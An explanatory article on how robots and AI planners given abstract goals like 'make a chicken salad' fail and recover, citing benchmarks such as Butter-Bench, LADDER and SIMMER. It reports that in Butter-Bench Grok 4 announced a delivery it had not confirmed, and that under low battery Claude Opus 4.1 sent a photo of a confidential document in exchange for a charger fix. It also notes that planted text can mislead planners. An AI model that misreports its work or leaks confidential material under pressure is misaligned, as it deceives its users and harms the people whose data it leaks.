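# Resilience of AI-enabled technical systems: how robots and machines given abstract tasks fail and recover

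## What resilience means for a machine that is given a goal

Resilience is a system's ability to keep working when something goes wrong, or to recover afterwards. Engineers use the term for power grids, computers and hospitals. Resilience matters more for robots now that people have begun to give them goals instead of programs. A goal such as "make a chicken salad" is an abstract task because it describes an end state in ordinary language but not the steps to reach it. The machine has to work out the steps, carry them out, and detect and correct any that go wrong.

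An engineer wrote and tested every movement of a welding robot in a car factory, and arranged the surroundings so that each car body arrives in the same place. If a part is missing, a sensor stops the line and a technician comes. Most of the line's resilience comes from the fixtures and the technician rather than the robot. A robot asked to make a salad in a kitchen has much less of this support, and an engineer cannot test its program in advance because the program does not exist until someone asks for the salad. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, uses the term "open-world" for settings that nobody can fully predict or specify, and concludes that no single fixed solution will suit all of them. Its examples are autonomous cars, warehouse robots and robots that work beside people.

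### The parts of the machine

In a common design, four components share the work. The planner turns the abstract task into a sequence of steps. It is often a large language model and sometimes a symbolic search program, which looks for a chain of actions leading from the present state to the goal. For the chicken salad, a planner might produce this:

1. Open the refrigerator.
2. Take out the raw chicken.
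3. Take out the lettuce.
4. Take out the tomatoes.
5. Close the refrigerator.
6. Put the chicken on the cutting board.
7. Pick up the knife.
8. Cut the chicken into strips.
9. Put the pan on the stove and switch on the heat.
10. Move the chicken into the pan.
11. Fry the chicken until no pink is left.
12. Switch off the heat.
13. Wash the board and the knife.
14. Wash the lettuce and the tomatoes.
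15. Cut the lettuce.
16. Cut the tomatoes.
17. Take a bowl from the shelf.
18. Put the chicken and the vegetables into the bowl.
19. Pour on the dressing.
20. Toss the salad and set the bowl on the table.

Each step calls on a skill, which the robot can execute as a unit. In symbolic planning, a skill has a precondition (what must be true before the robot can start) and an effect (what the skill makes true). For "take out the lettuce", the precondition is that the refrigerator is open, and the effect is that the lettuce is on the counter. Some skills are hand-written motion routines. Others come from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned control policy that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. Many VLAs output action chunks, short sequences of movements that the robot executes before the policy receives a new image. If a tomato rolls away mid-chunk,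 the arm keeps moving towards where the tomato was.

Perception turns sensor readings into an estimate of the scene, such as where the knife lies and whether the refrigerator door is open. The runtime monitor tracks execution and raises an alarm when it classifies the task as failing. After an alarm, the robot can try the step again, request a new plan, or stop and call a person.

This loop is older than language-model planners. *Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Mujumdar, Mohalik and Badrinath, 2018) describes a goal-driven system with a monitor, an analyser, a planner and an executor, a structure taken from an IBM architecture for self-managing computers. Before each action, the monitor compares the current state with the action's precondition, and a mismatch means that something has disturbed the plan. This test works only if somebody has written the preconditions down.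 Usually nobody has done so for a learned policy, which causes much of the difficulty in the newer systems.

Researchers test many VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop manipulation tasks, and on harder variants such as LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Recover. Resetting a simulated table takes almost no effort, so a laboratory can run thousands of trials. But most of the tasks are far shorter than making a salad, and failures cause no physical damage.

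### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of computing systems that people can justifiably trust, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, though everyday speech can call all three "failures". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. For example, if a loose screw causes a robot to misjudge its position and ruin a dinner, the loose screw is the fault, the wrong position estimate is the error, and ruining the dinner is the failure.

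Faults cause errors, errors spread until they reach the boundary of a component, and the failure of one component becomes a fault for the next. Suppose a screw in the robot's camera mount has worked loose. This fault stays dormant as long as the camera sits straight. At step 7 the camera tilts, causing an error in the estimated position of the knife, which is now three centimetres off. The perception component fails when it passes the wrong position to the grasping skill, and for the grasping skill this failure is a new, external fault. The gripper misses the knife. If nothing intervenes, the robot makes cutting motions with an empty gripper, and the person at the table gets no salad.

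Avižienis and colleagues name two things that can stop an error from causing a failure. The system may contain redundancy, such as a second camera on the wrist, or its ordinary behaviour may remove the error, as when a fresh image overwrites the bad position before the arm moves. An undetected error is called latent, and it can cause a failure many steps later.

What counts as a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A dropped tomato is a failure of the grasping skill, but not for the person waiting for dinner, provided the robot picks it up and washes it. A robot with poor skills can still finish its tasks if it recovers well, so success rates for single skills and for whole tasks measure different things.

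Under the 2004 definition, a service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The second kind of failure matters more for a salad robot than for a welding robot, because the welding robot has a long specification and the salad robot has only a sentence. A salad with walnuts in it complies with that sentence but may put an allergic guest in hospital.

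### Reliability, robustness and resilience

Calvert (2026), in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, distinguishes between reliability, robustness and resilience in robots. Reliability means that the robot should complete the task every time under similar conditions or, if it fails, fail consistently. Robustness is its tolerance of disturbances, such as a light push, unexpected friction or a change in daylight. Resilience covers what the robot does once the task has stopped going to plan. It may repeat the action, alter the grasp, or abandon the mission and do something else.

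His own experiments illustrate the difference. In January 2026, a Unitree H1-2 humanoid opened a door 32 times in a row in about five minutes. This is good evidence of reliability but almost none of resilience, since the robot had no failure to recover from. In April 2024, an earlier humanoid, Nadia, tried to open a door while a person interfered. It retried five times and then walked through. This single demonstration shows resilience of a limited kind, because a programmer had expected the gripper to slip off the handle and had written the retry logic in advance.

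Mujumdar and colleagues made a similar distinction precise. They describe a hazard as a pair of states (s, t), where something can force the system from s into t. A plan leads from a current state c to a goal g.

- The plan is robust if its path never passes through a state s in which a hazard can strike.
- The plan is resilient if, for every hazard on its path, another plan leads from the resulting state t to g.
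- The plan is fragile if at least one hazard on its path leads to a state t from which no plan reaches g.

A glass bowl might slip from a robot's wet gripper at step 17 and break. The robot's plan is robust to breakage if it uses a steel bowl instead. If it uses the glass bowl, the plan is resilient when there is a spare in the cupboard and fragile when there isn't. The definition requires only that a second plan exists. It is simple partly because it leaves out most of what is hard in practice, including whether the monitor detects the broken bowl, whether the planner finds the other plan, and whether dinner is still on time.

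### Rival definitions

In its oldest sense, resilience means returning to a former state. Strigini (2012), in *Fault tolerance and resilience*, traces the word to the Latin *resilire*, "to jump back", and to its use for materials that regain their shape after compression. In this sense, a robot that stops completely is still resilient if it starts working again.

Another sense of resilience emphasizes continuing to operate at reduced performance. Avižienis and colleagues describe a degraded mode, in which a system that has lost some functions still offers a useful subset of them. In *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021) combined several definitions from the US standards institute NIST into one that includes operating in a degraded state, then recovering full capability in a time that suits the mission. A robot that finds no tomatoes and makes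 the salad without them is resilient in this sense, though the person who asked for the salad decides whether the result is acceptable.

In its most ambitious sense, resilience means adapting to changes nobody foresaw. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, complained that engineers had mostly used "resilient" as a synonym for "fault tolerant", and proposed the definition "persistence of dependability when facing changes" instead. The changes may be foreseen, foreseeable or unforeseen, and may unfold over seconds or years. Resilience engineering, a school of safety research concerned with hospitals, railways and industrial plants, also tends to include adaptation to the unforeseen. *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems* (Campean, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) applies Hollnagel's definition from that field to robots. Under this definition,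 a resilient system can adjust before, during or after a disturbance, in both expected and unexpected conditions.

*Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future* (Woods, 2015) sorts the uses of the word "resilience" into four groups. A short summary, *The Four Concepts Of Resilience*, lists them as rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility (the capacity to stretch when something unexpected happens) and sustained adaptability over a system's whole life. Robustness is one kind of resilience in this scheme, whereas *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy* (Alexis, 2020) makes it one of three ingredients of resilience, alongside redundancy and resourcefulness. Calvert treats robustness and resilience as different properties.

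The disagreement over what resilience means is partly about words, but the choice of definition affects design and testing. Robustness and rebound can conflict. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which withstand more than wooden ones but cost more and make restoration harder. An experimenter can test rebound by knocking a tomato out of a robot's gripper and timing the recovery. Testing adaptation to the unforeseen is harder because it requires a disturbance that the designers did not anticipate, and they will anticipate it once the test is published.

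Strigini points out that a recovery mechanism free to invent its own responses may itself behave in unforeseen and harmful ways. Designers accept this risk because such a mechanism handles surprises better. He was writing before language-model planners, but the trade-off applies closely to them. A planner can suggest kitchen scissors when the knife is missing because it isn't limited to a fixed list of responses, and for the same reason it can suggest something dangerous.

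For a robot with an abstract task, a modest definition of resilience seems the most useful: after something goes wrong, the robot still reaches the goal or an acceptable part of it or, if it can do neither, stops without causing harm. Alexis argues that a robot must be able to recognise situations beyond its abilities and use this to decide whether to change or suspend the mission.

### The performance curve

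Engineers often draw resilience as a curve of performance over time. The curve is level until a disturbance strikes, then drops, stays low for a while and climbs again. The depth of the drop, the time to recover and the level regained describe the curve's shape. If Q(t) is performance at time t and Q₀ is the normal level, the total loss is the area between the two, which is the integral of Q₀ − Q(t) over the disturbance.

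Suppose the salad robot normally completes one step a minute and drops the chicken on the floor at step 10. It spends four minutes fetching and cutting another piece. Its performance falls to zero during that time and then returns to its full level, so the robot loses four steps' worth of work. If there is no more chicken in the refrigerator, the robot can go straight on to making a green salad. It then recovers faster in steps per minute, but the meal never reaches the level that the person asked for.

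The curve depends on what one chooses to measure, and unlike a production line, a task that the robot performs once has no natural throughput. The curve stays perfectly level when a robot skips step 13 and cuts the lettuce on a board wet with raw chicken. Robots in daily use are easier to measure, for example by the hours they work between calls for human help.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Recovery matters because small risks accumulate over a long task. If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and the steps fail independently, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A robot that has a 95% chance of completing each of twenty steps would therefore complete the whole task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

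If the monitor detects a share d of the failures and the robot repairs a share r of those detected, each step succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)dr. With d at 80% and r at 70%, the robot recovers from 56% of its failed steps. Per-step success rises from 95% to 97.8%, and the task succeeds about 64% of the time. To get the same result without recovery, engineers would have to cut the failure rate of every skill by more than half.

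| Failures detected | Detected failures repaired | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | none | 95.0% | 36% |
| 80% | 70% | 97.8% | 64% |
| 100% | 70% | 98.5% | 74% |
| 80% | 100% | 99.0% | 82% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.5% | 91% |

The formula depends only on the product of d and r, so excellent repair cannot make up for a monitor that misses failures. At 80% detection, even perfect repair leaves almost one salad in five spoiled. To complete 95% of tasks, the robot would have to recover from about 19 of every 20 failed steps.

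A long run of successes can make a robot look more reliable than it is. A robot that opened doors only 91% of the time would still open 32 in a row about one time in twenty, but it would complete a task of twenty steps, each with the same 91% success rate, only 15% of the time. In July 2024 Calvert's team had Nadia attempt three doors in succession. It got through two and fell after opening the third.

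All these figures assume that steps fail independently, but real steps often do not. Avižienis and colleagues call faults with a common cause related faults. These tend to produce similar errors, which lead to common-mode failures. A common cause can make the whole task succeed more often than the bare product pⁿ implies. If every step fails in the one kitchen in twenty that is too dark for the camera and succeeds in the others, each step has a 95% success rate, and so does the whole task.

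Assuming that a retry fails independently of the first attempt usually overestimates how well a robot recovers. A robot that succeeds at each step of a 20-step task 95% of the time completes the whole task 36% of the time. If the failures are chance slips, detecting every failure and retrying each failed step once raises the completion rate to about 95%, because the retries also succeed 95% of the time. If each failure has a persistent cause, such as a transparent bowl that the camera cannot pick out, the retry fails in the same way and the rate stays at 36%. Dependability engineers call faults that reproduce reliably "solid" and other faults "elusive", and retrying helps mainly with elusive faults. A shared cause can also disable the monitor. If the monitor relies on the same tilted camera as the grasping skill, it may not detect that the gripper is empty.

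Mistakes in earlier steps can also affect later ones. If the chicken strips are cut too thick at step 8, step 11 is more likely to fail, and a good repair at step 11 has to account for the thickness. The formula also assumes that a repair uses no time or resources and does no harm, and it ignores false alarms. An average repair rate of 70% can also obscure the fact that some failures can't be undone. A robot can usually recover from dropping a tomato, but it can recover from burning the chicken only if there is more in the refrigerator.

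## Where failures begin, from the instruction to the movement

When a robot ruins a salad, the failure may have begun anywhere between the instruction and the movement. The person may have meant a different dish, the planner may have left out a step, or the gripper may have dropped the tomato. Engineers need to know which happened, because improving the gripper won't fix a bad plan. The source isn't always obvious, since an error often shows up in a lower layer than the one where it began. For example, if the plan leaves out picking up the knife, the visible failure occurs when the arm tries to cut.

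### The instruction

"Make a chicken salad" has at least two common readings. The twenty-step plan produces salad leaves with fried chicken, but the person may have wanted cold chicken in mayonnaise for sandwiches. In that case, the robot can execute every step correctly and still make the wrong dish.

The wording of an instruction can cause failures even when its meaning is clear. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys experiments in which language models gave different answers to logically equivalent prompts, and others in which irrelevant details disrupted their reasoning. A planner this sensitive to wording might include washing the lettuce when someone asks for "a chicken salad" but omit it when someone asks for "a salad with some chicken in it".

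The newest models follow instructions well, though phrasing still affects them. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, tested four of them on simulated robots: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Each model received camera images, chose where the gripper should go next, then received new images of the result. On tasks that test understanding, such as picking the block of the right colour or obeying an either-or condition, the four scored between 86% and 99% in October 2026. The scores include partial credit for half-finished tasks, so they are not success rates. When the experimenters reworded the instructions without changing their intent, Astra's score fell 13 points from 99%, its smallest loss among the five kinds of disturbance they tried.

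Somebody can also mislead a planner deliberately, by placing text or objects in the scene where the camera will pick them up.

### The plan

The Embodied Agent Interface, a 2024 benchmark for language models that plan household tasks, separated several kinds of planning error. They carry over easily to the salad:

- **Hallucination:** the plan names something that isn't there, such as a cucumber in a kitchen without one.
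- **Affordance error:** the plan asks for an action that the object does not allow, such as switching on the salad bowl.
- **Missing step:** the plan skips step 7, so the robot has no knife in its gripper when it starts to cut.
- **Wrong order:** the robot closes the refrigerator before it has taken out the tomatoes.
- **Additional step:** the robot tries to open a refrigerator that is already open.

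A robot that checks preconditions will detect the missing knife at once. These checks won't detect that the plan omits washing the board, because every later skill can still start with the board unwashed.

More recent measurements suggest that models have become good at the simplest part of planning, splitting an instruction into its parts. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long manipulation tasks, contains instructions that require up to ten object placements. The best vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text and answers in text, split the instructions correctly 93.1% of the time. The models were worse at tracking the state of the scene, where none scored above 70.8%.

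The 93.1% is weak evidence of performance on recipes, because splitting "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate" into two placements is much easier than planning a salad. The instruction already names both objects and their destination, whereas a salad plan has to include steps that nobody mentioned, such as washing the knife.

### Butter-Bench: decisions without an arm

When a robot both makes decisions and grasps objects, it is hard to tell whether a failure came from a bad decision or a bad grasp. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at the AI-testing company Andon Labs avoided this problem in *Butter-Bench* (2025) by using a robot that does not grasp objects. Their TurtleBot 4 resembles a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. Its built-in software handles mapping and obstacle avoidance. The language model only chooses among high-level actions, such as driving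 a certain distance, going to a map coordinate, taking a photograph, docking, or sending a message.

The errand was to "pass the butter". Models consistently failed an early version that limited each drive to four metres, so the researchers split the errand into five subtasks and kept a version of the whole:

- **Search:** drive from the charging dock to the exit and find some delivered packages.
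- **Infer:** work out which package contains butter. One paper bag carried a snowflake and the words "keep refrigerated".
- **Absence:** notice that the person is not at the marked desk, then ask or look elsewhere.
- **Wait:** stay until the person confirms having taken the butter.
- **Plan:** reach the kitchen in drives of at most four metres.
- **Whole errand:** collect the butter in the kitchen, deliver it and return to the dock within 15 minutes, with no limit on the length of a drive.

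Each model attempted each task five times. Three people also steered the robot through the tasks with the same tools, knowing neither the tasks nor the layout in advance. These are the completion rates from October 2025:

| | Search | Infer | Absence | Wait | Plan | Whole errand | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
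| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The order of the leading models means little, because Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 12 of its 30 runs and Claude Opus 4.1 completed 11. The gap between the models and people is far too large to explain by chance. However, the human score on the waiting task is uncertain, because Sharrock and colleagues give 67% in the table but elsewhere put human success on confirmation-dependent tasks at 50%.

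The models failed for different reasons. Every model failed the absence task all five times. In the waiting task, Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, then docked six seconds later, before anyone could have replied. On the long route, models kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, regardless of the walls. The researchers attributed Opus's 60% success rate on that route to luck, because failed attempts made the robot drift round a corner until the kitchen was within range.

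A sensible precaution can also lead to failure, as it did for Opus in one run of the butter-bag task. Opus picked out the right bag but tried to get a better view before answering. It turned 45 degrees one way and 90 degrees back, then another 90, lost its bearings and gave up. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although gathering more evidence is often better than guessing.

A robot can also fail by asking too many clarifying questions. Gemini ER 1.5, a version that Google trained for robots, failed three of its five attempts at the whole errand this way. It also scored lower overall than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, so extra training on robot tasks did not improve judgement here. Gemini 2.5 Pro once took "pass the butter" as a reference to a scene from the cartoon *Rick and Morty* and replied with lines from the show instead of fetching anything.

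Some accidents involved several layers at once. Models often failed to tell stairs from ramps. Once, the robot drove closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, and went over the edge because its driving was imprecise.

The best-known incident happened during early development, not in a scored run. The battery was low, the charging dock wasn't working, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept receiving the instruction to redock. In its first two replies, it sensibly reported that docking had timed out and recommended that a person check the dock's power and position. After about twenty attempts, the model was generating pages of parody, including a therapy session for "docking anxiety" and a musical. The loop is a bigger problem for resilience than the parody, because the model's correct advice to fetch a person neither ended the loop nor changed the instruction.

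The team could not reproduce the episode in newer models. After each failed attempt, Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capitals and emojis. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a June 2026 podcast interview, co-founder Lukas Petersson said that later models had not behaved this way to the same extent.

The incident inspired a further test, in which the researchers made the battery run low and offered to fix the charger in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, possibly because it did not recognise the document as confidential. GPT-5 did not send the picture but disclosed where the laptop was.

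### Perception

A sound plan still fails if the robot gets the scene wrong. At step 3, the robot may mistake a cabbage for the lettuce. At step 11, steam from the pan may fog the camera, so the robot cannot tell whether the chicken is still pink.

Models that follow instructions about equally well with clean images can differ widely when the images are poor. With clean images, the four models that Huang and colleagues tested scored within 14 points of each other on instruction following. The experimenters then dropped random frames, covered part of the lens and added noise. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 20 points and still scored 76%, while GPT-6.1 Sol lost 77 points and fell to about 19%, although the two had scored almost the same with clean images. The experimenters ran each case only once per model, so small gaps in these results are unreliable, but the gap between these two models is large.

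### Movement

The arm can fail even when the robot knows what to do and has located everything correctly. A wet tomato slips out of the gripper, the elbow hits the open refrigerator door, or the knife stalls halfway through the chicken.

General-purpose models are weakest here. In the same October 2026 tests, the four models scored only 39% to 47% on manipulation tasks such as pouring, scooping and holding a pot, compared with 63% to 66% for specialised control policies. All four scored zero on stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of steps. Huang and colleagues attribute most manipulation failures to a limited understanding of how to grasp particular objects. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness outside simulation. The researchers gave nine models direct control of physical arms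 on six tasks and concluded that the models were not yet precise or efficient enough to finish within a practical number of actions.

Specialised policies also struggle, especially on cheap hardware. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) compared three VLAs (π0.5, Wall-X and SmolVLA) with ACT, an older kind of policy that learns only from demonstrations of the task. The SO-101 is a low-cost tabletop arm with imprecise motors and some play in its joints. Each policy trained on 100 human demonstrations per task, then attempted each of the four tasks 20 times, for a total of 320 trials.

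Averaged over the tasks, the π0.5 policy succeeded 56% of the time, Wall-X 51%, ACT 34% and SmolVLA 33%. Moving a pen from left to right worked in 70% to 95% of trials. Packing several snacks into a box worked in 10% to 55%, and putting a pink block on a plate and removing the other blocks worked in only 0% to 10%.

Yu and Qiu conclude that unstable execution is the dominant source of failure. Adding up their counts for the four policies gives the following picture of the 181 failed trials:

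| Type of failure | What happens | Failed trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp instability | The gripper misses the object or lets it slip | 171 (94%) |
| Repetition loop | The arm repeats movements without making progress | 171 (94%) |
| State mismatch | The policy carries on as if an earlier step had worked | 130 (72%) |
| Precision misalignment | The arm is slightly off where the task needs accuracy | 17 (9%) |

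The percentages add up to far more than 100, although the stated method assigned each failed trial a single main cause. The categories therefore describe what went wrong during a trial rather than what started it. A missed grasp can lead to repeated attempts and then to carrying an empty gripper to the plate, and one such trial would count three times. ACT's most common category was state mismatch, at 98% of failures, rather than either of the two that make up "unstable execution". The origin of failures is also unclear in the block-sorting task, which was meant to test whether a policy connects words with the right object, because 75 of its 77 failures involved an unstable grasp.

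Unstable grasping is very common on this arm, but the study does not establish how many more tasks would have succeeded with a steadier arm. The policies recovered on only 19 of the 127 occasions that Yu and Qiu counted as opportunities to recover. The best policy, π0.5, recovered on 8 of 26.

Learned policies can fail at long tasks more often than their success rate on single steps would suggest. The policies in *LADDER* placed one object successfully 85.4% of the time. If placements failed independently, they would place five in a row about 45% of the time, but they never completed the five-object task. They had trained on demonstrations of single placements and received the whole instruction at once. Giving the policy one placement at a time, with a VLM checking each result, raised success with five objects to 8.3%. The benchmark keeps object sizes constant as tasks get longer, so individual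 objects do not become harder to grip, though the table becomes more crowded.

One study concludes that physical execution limits robots given abstract tasks more than planning does. The best system used no learned policy. Instead, GPT-6 Astra chose among ready-made motion routines and completed about 62% of tasks, compared with roughly 25% for the best systems built on learned policies, though it was slow and expensive to run. The ready-made motions may not explain the whole gap, because this system also used a different decision-maker and received exact depth measurements from the simulator.

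Execution seems to be the main limit when the instruction spells out the steps and the robot stays at one table. In Butter-Bench, the best model failed 60% of the time even though the robot had no arm to control. But the models it tested were a year older, and they failed mostly at reading maps and dealing with people, which a tabletop placement task doesn't require. A robot that carries dinner to someone in another room needs these abilities as well as reliable execution.

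### Steps that only look finished

If the gripper closes just beside the lettuce at step 3, a second attempt might fix the error. But if the robot counts the step as done, it goes through the washing motions with an empty gripper, and the salad has no lettuce.

Systems that run learned policies are prone to moving on after a failed step because many of these policies have no signal for "finished". In *LADDER*, the policy keeps moving until other software switches it to the next step. The simplest method switches after a fixed time. Another waits until the gripper opens after being closed for a long time, which shows that an attempt has ended but not that it worked. Both methods therefore need a separate check that the step succeeded.

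A robot can also undo a step after a check has correctly confirmed it. It may put the tomatoes into the bowl at step 18, then tip the bowl over at step 19 while reaching for the dressing. A camera check at the end of step 18 would have shown nothing wrong. *LADDER* therefore scores a task on the state of the table at the end of the run, and records placements that the robot completed but later undid as a separate cause of failure.

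### Errors in the computation itself

The computer that runs all these components can also make mistakes. Chips use less energy at a lower voltage, which suits a battery-powered robot, but some signals then arrive too late and bits flip from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how many of these errors a robot's software can tolerate. They flipped random bits in the results of matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in a neural network.

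The researchers' main test system was JARVIS-1, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft. Its planner is a language model that breaks a goal such as "obtain an iron sword" into subtasks, typically between 5 and 20. A smaller network, the controller, chooses the individual actions, often hundreds per subtask. The researchers injected errors into the planner and the controller separately. The success rate collapsed when the error rate in the planner was near 2 bits in 100 million, but errors in the controller did not cause a collapse until they reached about 1 bit in 10,000, which is 5,000 times higher.

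Xie and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how often each component runs. One plan guides a long series of actions, so a single bad instruction can send the agent off course for a long time. The controller chooses a new action at every step, so it can correct its previous choice. Several different actions are also often acceptable, whereas a corrupted language model may produce nonsensical text. In the kitchen, a plan that leaves out the frying spoils the meal, while a brief jerk of the arm lasts only until the next action chunk.

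They also found a cause inside the language model. Many of its layers feed into a normalisation step, which rescales a set of numbers using values such as their mean μ and spread σ. Large language models tend to contain a few numbers far bigger than the rest, which make μ and σ sensitive to faults. In one example, an injected error shifted the planner's μ from 5.36 to 9.93, which distorted the whole set. The controller's numbers are more even, and an error there moved σ only from 7.05 to 7.21.

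How well the controller tolerates errors depends on what it is doing. While the agent wandered in search of a tree, errors only changed its path. Once it was chopping, which requires an exact sequence of strikes, the same kind of error could ruin the subtask. To save energy, the researchers' system therefore lowers the controller's voltage when many actions would work and raises it when few would. They also added circuits that set impossibly large results to zero and changed the planner's weights to spread out the extreme numbers. Together, these measures cut the energy spent on computation by 40.6% on average without reducing task success.

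In Minecraft, a wrong movement rarely does lasting damage, and the agent can try again. A robot holding a kitchen knife has less room for error, so its controller may tolerate fewer flipped bits than one tested in Minecraft.

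## Errors that give no signal, and how plans are checked before the machine moves

If the planner leaves out step 13 of the salad plan, washing the board and the knife, the robot cuts the lettuce on a board wet from raw chicken. Every skill still starts and finishes normally, so no alarm sounds, and the robot serves a salad that could make people ill.

Many robots with language-model planners make a plan, execute it, and plan again if a step fails. As Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out in *SIMMER*, a benchmark for kitchen planning, this loop assumes that an error will block a step and that a new plan can then fix the error. Neither assumption holds when a robot puts lettuce on a dirty board. The dirt doesn't block any step, and once the lettuce has touched the board, no new plan will make that lettuce safe to eat raw.

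- **Immediate failure:** a step cannot start because its precondition is false, as when the robot tries to chop a lettuce that is still in the refrigerator.
- **Latent failure:** every step works, but the result is spoiled. A cake without baking powder goes into the oven normally and fails to rise.
- **Irreversible failure:** no available action can still reach the goal.

Some latent failures are reversible: a robot that forgot to salt a soup can add the salt later if something reveals the mistake in time. But most of the latent failures Lu and colleagues found in their tests were irreversible. A failure can also be both irreversible and immediately obvious, as when the only glass bowl breaks on the floor, although SIMMER counts irreversible failures only among latent ones.

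### SIMMER's kitchen

The kitchen in SIMMER consists entirely of text and rules. It has 77 actions and 262 objects, which allow about 46,800 realistic combinations. Lu and colleagues collected recipes from the websites wikiHow and Instructables, used GPT-5.4 to draft the definitions, and corrected them by hand. This is the definition of grabbing:

| Part of the definition | Content |
| --- | --- |
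| Action | grab (object) |
| Preconditions | the agent's hands are empty; the object is grabbable |
| Effect | the agent is holding the object |

Six language models each received 100 recipe tasks and a full written description of the kitchen. For each task, the model wrote the whole plan in one go. The tasks involve 26.6 actions on average.

A program then executes each plan in two phases. In the first, it checks the preconditions of every action, records any violation as an immediate failure, and updates the state of the kitchen. It also tracks how contamination spreads from raw meat to the board, and from the board to the next food that touches it. In the published pseudocode, a violated precondition does not end the run, so one plan can accumulate several failures. In the second phase, the program inspects the final state and counts contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and appliances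 that are still on as latent failures.

These are the results from March 2026, as percentages of each model's plans:

| Model | No failures | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 66% | 32% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 74% | 56% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 85% | 29% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 96% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 99% | 46% | 34% |
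| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 99% | 52% | 45% |

Most immediate failures occurred because models lost track of the agent's physical limits, especially that it can hold only one object at a time. The most common latent failure was contamination through contact. Models also left out precautions that recipes rarely mention, such as washing eggs before cracking them, and skipped chores after the dish was ready. In one plan, GPT-5.4 had the agent handle raw bacon, then touch the bread and the Parmesan with unwashed hands, and leave the stove on.

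### Self-critique and foresight

Lu and colleagues tried two remedies that need no feedback from the kitchen. In self-critique, the model receives its own draft with a checklist and writes a corrected plan. In what they call counterfactual foresight, before committing to each step, the model checks what the agent is holding, whether the step's preconditions are met, what the step will change and whether it creates a hazard, and revises the step if necessary.

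| Model | No failures: critique / foresight | Latent: critique / foresight | Irreversible: critique / foresight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% / 24% | 29% / 24% | 24% / 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 54% | 14% / 17% | 14% / 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44% / 52% | 16% / 20% | 16% / 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2% / 26% | 42% / 35% | 40% / 30% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% / 1% | 39% / 37% | 39% / 37% |
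| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% / 0% | 46% / 43% | 45% / 43% |

Self-critique helped GPT-5.4 and Claude a great deal but did little for most of the other models. Average failures per plan rose for Gemini (from 2.47 to 3.01), DeepSeek (from 6.54 to 7.10) and Llama (from 6.53 to 6.76). Lu and colleagues suspect that weaker models cannot review a long plan reliably.

Foresight reduced the average number of failures for all six models. With GPT-5.4 and Claude, it did better than self-critique because it led to fewer immediate failures, but slightly more of their plans contained latent failures than with self-critique.

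The researchers also raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high for the foresight runs and switched on Claude's extended thinking, so the prompt may not account for all of the improvement. DeepSeek's results are better evidence for the method, because its settings stayed the same and its share of flawless plans rose from 1% to 26%.

Both prompts also name the hazards that the program later checks for. The foresight prompt, for example, mentions using one cutting board for raw protein and vegetables. In a separate test on GPT-5.4, tracking the state without the safety questions left latent failures unchanged, at about 1.1 per plan, while the safety questions alone halved them. The gains therefore show that strong models can apply a list of known hazards, but they are much weaker evidence that a model would think of a hazard that isn't on the list.

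### Testing preconditions and effects

Software other than a language model can also check a plan. Planning researchers usually write the rules in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description has a domain, which defines the actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. According to *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), VAL, a common validator, uses both to work through the plan from the initial state and check whether each action's preconditions are true. If the whole plan is executable, VAL compares the final state with the goal.

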